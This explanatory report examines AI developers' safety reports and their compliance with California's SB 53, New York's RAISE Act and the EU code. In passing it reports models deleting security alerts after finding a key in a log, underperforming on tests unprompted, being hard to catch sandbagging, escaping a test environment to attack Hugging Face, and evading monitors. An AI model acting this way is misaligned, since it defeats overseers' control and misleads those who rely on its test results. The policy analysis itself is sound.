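The evidence for the trap is examples like this one, which have another possible explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI write some of the longest reports, but they also make some of the most capable models, which would attract critics anyway. Missing reports bring bad coverage too, as Google found with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI with Grok 4. But when a report is missing, critics tend to repeat one complaint until it appears, while a detailed report can give them new complaints for weeks. Critics can make the trap less severe by saying, as Mowshowitz did, whether they object to the release or to the process, and by checking whether rivals ran the same test and didn't report the result.

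### What does a company gain from a good report?

Business customers give developers the most obvious reason to report well, and the top three companies in Stanford's 2025 transparency index all sell mainly to them. But demand from buyers may be too weak on its own. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI suppliers tell public-sector buyers, asked vendors about a scheme to reward better fact sheets with badges and other benefits. Microsoft kept selling Grok 4.3 after finding it less safe than comparable models, so even a bad result doesn't necessarily lead a seller to drop a developer's model.

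Good reporting may also help a company recruit and keep safety researchers. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* linked his complaint to the later report of shorter testing. He objected to the company's priorities in general, so his departure is only indirect evidence that researchers care about published reports.

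A company that already publishes detailed reports has less to change when a law requires them, and lawmakers may copy its format. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for US legislation would require other developers to publish Risk Reports like the ones it already writes. Anthropic presents this as a safety measure, and it may well be one, but complying would also take less work for Anthropic than for rivals that have never written such a report. This advantage goes mainly to companies that already report well, so it gives Moonshot or xAI little reason to start publishing detailed reports.

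## What do the law and the EU code require, and have developers complied?

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety report no later than the day they release a model. No fine for breaking that rule had become public by mid-November. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, twice accused OpenAI of violating the law, and OpenAI denied it both times. The state sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's models, not over its reports.

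### The duties side by side

Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's reporting rules, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The law doesn't set the thresholds. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini for *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

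Each model's transparency report must summarise the assessments made under that framework. A system card with this information counts as the report. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

Singer and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois' SB 315 also requires outside audits from 2028. The table compares California and New York with the EU, where the AI Act sets the legal duties and companies can meet them by following the safety chapter of the Code of Practice.

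| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Much like California | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports and company details | The full Model Report |
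| When the model's report is due | Before or at deployment | Much like California | When the model enters the EU market, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
| Updates | Framework reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Much like California | Model Report reviewed at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
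| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with worldwide revenue of $40 billion could in theory face an EU fine of $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. California's penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about their models but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

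The EU code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it, such as Meta, must still show the EU's AI Office by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter.

Only the EU code has a grace period. A developer can deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report explaining why it went ahead with the release. That is three weeks. The 22 days that Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included 16 business days, so Google would have missed even this deadline by a day. (The comparison is loose, because the EU deadline concerns a confidential report and Google's card was public.)

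Signatories also have to update a Model Report when something, such as a serious incident, undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers after launch that its model is more dangerous than it thought may have to report an incident, but it doesn't have to revise the transparency report unless it substantially modifies the model.

### What does "before, or concurrently with" mean for a preview?

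SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it deploys a covered model. Deployment includes a public beta and probably a release to selected partners. Mayer Brown, a law firm, gives clients a slightly stricter rule, that the report must be on the developer's website before the developer makes a new model available to third parties.

The deadline is therefore the day the first outside customer gets access, and general availability doesn't start a new one. If OpenAI repeated its Deep Research launch today with a model covered by SB 53, the card would be 23 days late, regardless of the subscription price. Google also couldn't excuse a late card by arguing, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model was only a preview. OpenAI seems to have adapted, since it published one card for the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026 and another for the full release in July.

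A company doesn't need a second report at general availability unless it has substantially modified the model since the preview, as the company itself defines "substantially modified."

SB 53's exemption for evaluation clearly covers a laboratory that tests a model for dangers. It is harder to apply to "trusted testers" who report faults but also use the model for their own business. If a hundred companies have the model for two months and a few send comments, evaluation is probably not the main purpose of giving them access.

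Internal use doesn't trigger a public report. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its card came out, and SB 53 would not have required the card any sooner. Developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

The EU deadline for a Model Report depends on when the model enters the EU market, so a company that previews a model only in the United States has extra time to write the report while Americans are already using the model. Deep Research had a staggered release of this kind in February 2025, when for three days it was available to American subscribers but not to those in the EU.

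### GPT-5.3-Codex: did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release on February 5, 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the missing safeguards were those meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

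OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. It had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, but said it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

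Part of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supports the company. The model solved none of the long hacking tasks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. It did better in OpenAI's own network exercises, succeeding in 12 of 15 scenarios. But OpenAI counted a scenario as a success if the model completed it once in 16 attempts, which is weak evidence that the model can work reliably alone.

Other parts are awkward for OpenAI. It writes that the same exercises suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", which is close to the ability it says the model lacks, although a model can improve without reaching the level that matters. In one exercise, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. The exercise called for evading defences, but OpenAI had not intended that method to work.

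Apollo Research scored the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's defence is such an argument. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people covertly, though it sometimes underperformed on tests without being told to.

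The main cyber safeguards OpenAI describes target malicious users. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, issuing strikes against accounts and checking identities. These may protect well against hackers, but they do little about a model that misleads its own developer.

OpenAI was also less cautious about long-range autonomy than about cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied that label because it couldn't rule it out. It couldn't definitively measure long-range autonomy either, but concluded that the model fell short. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the disputed safeguards.

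Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the dispute. All of them are critics of OpenAI's practice, and no neutral body has ruled on the question.

Even if the text was ambiguous, that would be only a partial defence under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to comply with its framework. A court might still read an unclear sentence in OpenAI's favour, or treat an honest mistake as less serious when setting the penalty.

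A developer that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI explained its framework in a system card, which was probably not enough if the explanation changed the rule. The explanation left the rule unchanged only if the framework already had that meaning when OpenAI wrote it, which the critics dispute.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument that OpenAI should have settled the wording before release. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on how a court would read the framework and on an ability that nobody could measure well.

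### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: the missing tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had since released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without stating each model's risk tier under the framework. The group was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July.

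OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and frameworks. It called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new one explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

The new framework is less definite than the complaint suggests. OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it is still studying. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed itself to different protections for each tier, but in the framework OpenAI only promises "appropriate" measures suited to the model and its use. OpenAI also doesn't explicitly promise to publish the tiers, though it says it will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch.

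For cyberattacks and weapons, the omission makes little practical difference. The highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, and the middle weapons tier closely matches "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI reported that Astra reached both of those levels, so a reader with the two frameworks can work out that the model probably belongs in Tier 3 for cyberattacks and Tier 2 for weapons.

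Nobody can do that for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which is only part of this risk. OpenAI calls the other parts of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and it could argue that it isn't ready to apply them. But it also writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of this risk. It says its method for manipulation is still at an early stage, but doesn't say this about loss of control.

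At Tier 2, the middle tier for loss of control, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its reasoning. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI admitted in the Astra card that it probably couldn't catch the model covertly failing tests on purpose, which points to the evasion described in Tier 2, and possibly Tier 3. OpenAI was in the best position to judge whether Astra is also skilled enough for either tier, but it didn't publish a judgement.

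SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it makes under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, it left an important result out of the summary. If it didn't, it needs to explain why a tier wasn't appropriate or practicable for a risk it had been warning the public about since July. OpenAI could plausibly defend the Astra card by saying that the many alignment tests in it summarise the assessment well enough without a tier, since the law requires a summary and doesn't mention tiers.

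OpenAI may also include the tiers in the confidential Model Report it prepares for the EU. In its framework, OpenAI treats Model Reports and California's transparency reports as the same document under two names. But California's report must be public, so reporting a result only to the AI Office would not satisfy SB 53.

OpenAI's reliance on the Preparedness Framework has another weakness. That policy covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new framework, like SB 53, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A finding under the older policy therefore doesn't automatically apply under the law, even where their thresholds use the same words.

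The complaint is therefore weak on cyberattacks and weapons but much stronger on loss of control, where the public lacks a conclusion and can't work it out independently. Even that omission is not an obvious violation, because OpenAI's wording leaves it considerable discretion.

### Have other developers complied?

The simplest way to violate SB 53 is to release a model before publishing its report. Here, xAI's 2026 record looks worse than OpenAI's, because xAI released both Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 before publishing their model cards, after the law had taken effect.

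Whether these were violations depends on three facts: whether each model's training passed the computing threshold above which the law applies, whether xAI published the required information on another page before the card, and, for Grok 4.20, when the beta began. An investigator could establish all three quickly, whereas the disputes about OpenAI depend on what its frameworks mean.

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

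Gallagher writes that Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update. Google later said it had done more safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, but Google has not confirmed this. If so, some customers would have had the model without a card, though only for seven days, and Google's first answer about its evaluations would have been misleading.

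xAI also had an earlier problem with its own rules. In August 2025 it adopted a policy that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the violation just after California's governor signed SB 53. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. The law was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty, but a large developer that did this now would be breaking the law unless its framework contained that exception.

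### What happens when a company's promises become binding

SB 53 makes it risky for a company to put a firm promise in its legal framework. Anthropic already had its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy when the law passed, but it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in order to comply. According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner and defines risk tiers without attaching any binding protections to them. OpenAI's May 2026 framework also defines risk tiers without binding protections.

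Both companies now have a detailed policy they present as voluntary and a looser one they present as their legal framework. The state would have a harder time enforcing the detailed policy than the legal framework, though a customer who reads the detailed one may think the state can enforce it. A false statement about managing catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53, whichever document it appears in.

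A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that companies are still learning how to test for these dangers and may need to change their methods several times a year. If every detail were binding, their lawyers would probably remove most of them, and the public would learn less. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to write good ones.

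Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to leaving them to the companies. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Until AI has such a board, requiring every framework to produce a minimum set of results, such as a finding for each category of risk, would help without telling companies how to run their tests. This requirement would also have settled most of the argument about Astra.

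### The enforcement record

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex. It has announced no penalty over either of the Midas Project's complaints.

The attack on Hugging Face produced a much faster response. On August 4, several states warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken state and federal law. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was also monitoring whether AI companies in general comply with state law.

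Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

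OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack and says it has cooperated with the attorney general. But the state complains, in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

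The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions running in OpenAI's research environment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would close part of this gap.

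The lawsuit could still affect safety reports. If the court accepts that general assurances about testing can deceive the public, a developer might be liable for a misleading passage in a system card under ordinary consumer law as well as SB 53. It could then owe far more than $1 million. Company lawyers might also become more cautious about what they allow into a card.

Compliance in Europe is harder to judge from outside. The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and Model Reports are confidential. If a developer submitted one a month late, the public would probably not find out unless the AI Office or the company disclosed it.

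### Who checks?

In a report for the Carnegie Endowment published six days before the lawsuit, Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

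Some disputes over what the law requires will be slow to resolve. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general write detailed rules, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. If a company and a watchdog disagree about what a "summary" must contain, they have to wait for a lawsuit or a new statute.

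The state also competes for technical experts with the companies it oversees. One of Carnegie's authors now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries. Another has moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the project, went to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't discredit the report.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. Companies deciding how much to invest in complying with SB 53 therefore can't be sure how long the law will last.

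Illinois' audits may provide the outside check that California lacks, but only from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors have to examine. For example, an auditor who compared the Astra card with OpenAI's framework could ask to see the loss-of-control assessment and check whether OpenAI had assigned a tier. If the framework had not mentioned tiers, the auditor could honestly report full compliance even if OpenAI had not assigned one.

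## Has public and political pressure changed what developers publish?

In 2025 neither California nor the EU could yet fine a developer for a late or missing safety report. Critics instead tried to embarrass developers with open letters, journalists' questions, public scorecards and, in xAI's case, posts by staff at rival companies. Reports often followed, but it is hard to show that the criticism caused them, because Google and xAI, which drew much of it, also had earlier promises to keep and new laws to prepare for.

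### The lawmakers' letter to Google DeepMind

On August 29, 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in a letter of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" over Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties, who sit in the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

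Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies also seemed to have broken their promises, and that his group had picked Google, whose DeepMind lab is based in London, because it was close by.

In Seoul, Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. The lawmakers complained that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, had then published a "minimal" card with no real detail on outside tests, and had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute was involved. They also rejected the excuse that the model was "experimental", since anyone on the internet could use it. They asked Google to do three things:

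- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the exact dates of their work.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". A spokesperson said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the same statement, which did not give the dates of those checks. Google told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after its release on March 25. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

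The statement was therefore accurate but easy to misread, because most people would take "no exception" to mean that the institute had tested the model before release. Tests after release can still find faults, but they can't inform the decision to release.

Google's Seoul commitment to outside evaluations applies only "as appropriate", so giving the institute late access did not clearly breach that commitment. The charge that Google broke its promise on disclosure is stronger. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google explicitly violated this promise by not stating whether governments took part in the evaluations, even after reporters asked. Google did not answer until the model had been out for five months.

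The lawmakers were less fair about what Google had published since April, mentioning only the minimal card. TIME reports that Google replaced that card on April 28 with a 17-page version containing results from specific evaluations. Readers therefore waited 34 days for substantial safety results, far less than the 94 days until the card's last revision. The results also mattered, because Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks, though it had not reached the danger threshold itself.

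### Criticism from xAI's competitors

Safety researchers at two of xAI's competitors were among those who criticized Grok 4 in July 2025. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He objected to the lack of a system card and of information about dangerous-capability tests, and wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called launching without documentation "reckless". Al-Sibai collected their posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

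Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post "since I work at a competitor", but that "it's not about competition". OpenAI, his employer, had itself been late with its system cards for GPT-4o and Deep Research, and had refused to write one for GPT-4.1. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues", but argued that, unlike xAI, they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented the findings.

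Anyone could check that xAI had published no card, so a competitor's motive for saying so matters little. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out the same omission. But Marks could not know what tests xAI had run internally. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had run no dangerous-capability tests, and xAI's card in August did contain some.

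xAI published that card about five weeks after the complaints, along with a safety framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, shows that the framework was already overdue. xAI had issued a draft six months earlier and promised an update within three. The criticism may have hurried xAI along, but the company had committed itself to the framework before anyone complained about Grok 4.

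The documents were also thin. According to the same post, xAI dropped the draft's thresholds for capability tests, and Grok 4's hacking results were well above the draft's examples. The first version of the card credited the UK's AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking ability. Within two days, xAI deleted the institute's name but kept the reassuring result, and it did not change the "last updated" date. xAI also said it had added protections against misuse, but for at least several days afterwards Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent.

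### Journalists and scorecards

On April 3, 2025, Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one with the production launch. According to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Nolan and Kahn published their article on April 9, and Google published the card a week later, while still calling the model a preview.

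If "production launch" meant general availability in June, the press may have brought the card forward by about two months. But Google had also changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" by then, and it had skipped a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model was only ever experimental. The evidence therefore also fits the explanation that Google had a rule that previews get cards.

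Press questions are a weak tool against a company that ignores them, as xAI did when Nolan asked about a card for Grok 4.

Scorecards compare companies' answers to the same questions, so readers can see when a company refuses to answer. One entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside organisations, what each tested, and the longest continuous access any of them had before release, which was between two and three weeks. The lawmakers were asking Google for much the same information.

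The best evidence that scorecards work is that companies disclosed new facts in 2024 because Stanford asked for them for its transparency index. The effect depends on companies taking part, and far fewer did the next year. Trackers can also catch unannounced changes, as AI Lab Watch did with the deleted name. OpenAI responded to The Midas Project's legal complaints with explanations but did not provide the missing risk tiers.

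Pressure has not always led to a report. OpenAI never wrote a system card for GPT-4.1, though it later published some safety scores. Mistral and Z.ai still had no full safety framework in July 2026.

### Before and after

| | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Release that drew the criticism | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: card after 22 days | Grok 4, July 2025: card after 42 days at most |
| A later flagship | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: card the same day | Grok 4.20, February 2026: card after 49 days, if the reported start of the beta is right |
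| Summer 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: card the same day | Grok 4.5: six days; Grok 4.6: same day |
| Danger thresholds | No finding in the first card; a finding for each risk area in the Gemini 3 report | No risk level for Grok 4.20 |
| Outside testers | None mentioned at first; for Gemini 3, named in the launch post but not in the safety report | One named and then deleted for Grok 4; unnamed for Grok 4.20 |

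Google's reporting clearly improved. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* describes Gemini 3 Pro as a preview rather than a finished product, but Google published its model card the same day. The longer safety report apparently came out that day too, because The Stack's launch coverage, *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform*, quotes from it. The report includes findings from outside testers. On chemical and biological weapons, for example, they found that the model might save trained users time but was of little use to less trained people, and sometimes made things worse for them.

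The letter is only one possible cause. Google issued a new version of its safety framework 24 days after the letter, on September 22, but a company of that size had probably been working on it since long before. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 came out in June, before the letter, and Google had promised it in May. OpenAI also resumed publishing reports on launch day that August, without a letter from Parliament.

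The EU's rules, which took effect in August 2025, explain more. They require a detailed risk assessment of a model around the time it enters the European market. Google's Gemini 3 report refers to "our systemic risk assessment", which is the EU's term. The rules would explain why Google had a full assessment ready by launch day. They don't fully explain why it published so much, because the EU code lets companies publish only a summary. But once the assessment existed, a public version took little extra work, and Google had good reason to avoid a second round of bad press.

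Pressure from the lawmakers more plausibly contributed to Google's openness about its testers. According to TechRound, Google named the UK institute in the Gemini 3 launch post, along with Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, the three companies it had first identified to TIME. Naming the institute on launch day implies that it had the model before the public did, unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also gave safety testers access to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode before offering it to subscribers. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the institute and again named the same three companies.

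Google still met only part of the demand. Its safety report refers to "third party evaluator(s)" without naming them or giving dates for their work. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter welcomed the launch-day card but couldn't understand why the testers were anonymous. Google's frontier safety page also has no timeline for future reports.

xAI's record is harder to credit to its critics. It went from no safety reports to regular ones, but Grok 4.20 had a longer gap than Grok 4, months after the criticism and weeks after SB 53 took effect. Neither shame nor the law got that card out on time. The law may have affected what xAI called its rules. The August 2025 policy was a "Risk Management Framework", whereas xAI assessed Grok 4.20 under a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a name that echoes the full title of the California act.

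Business customers could be another cause. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives the model's release date there as April 14, 2026, a week after the date on xAI's card, and Microsoft refers buyers of Grok 4.3 to xAI's card for details of the main risks. A large reseller may well insist on such a document. But xAI's direct customers evidently did not, since AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, a weak source, reports that developers got access on March 10, four weeks before the card.

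The improvement came in the summer of 2026, too long after the criticism of Grok 4 to be well explained by it. By then SpaceX owned the company. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that SpaceX had also gone public in June, which would give its lawyers another reason to want complete documentation. The article is on a site that seems to use AI writers, so this is only a possibility.

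### Does criticism make companies disclose less?

Some people worry that public criticism backfires, because a company that gets bad press for its candour may publish less next time.

There is some evidence that criticism has led developers to disclose less. A smaller share of companies agreed to submit a report to Stanford in 2025. xAI named the UK institute as an outside tester, removed the name within days, and named no outside tester for Grok 4.20. But none of these companies has cited criticism as the reason, and both changes may have other causes. Stanford had made its criteria harder to meet, and the institute may have asked xAI to remove its name.

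Overall, criticism does not appear to have made developers publish less. Google published more after the criticism of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish long reports with unflattering results, although critics have used those results against them for years. xAI got some of the harshest criticism when it had published nothing, so withholding reports does little to prevent criticism.

The worry is more convincing for firm promises. In August 2025 xAI replaced its draft thresholds with a few looser limits, then released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying. Critics noticed because xAI had published both the limit and the model's score. A company caught this way can avoid a repeat by no longer stating which result would stop a release, even if it keeps publishing test results on launch day.
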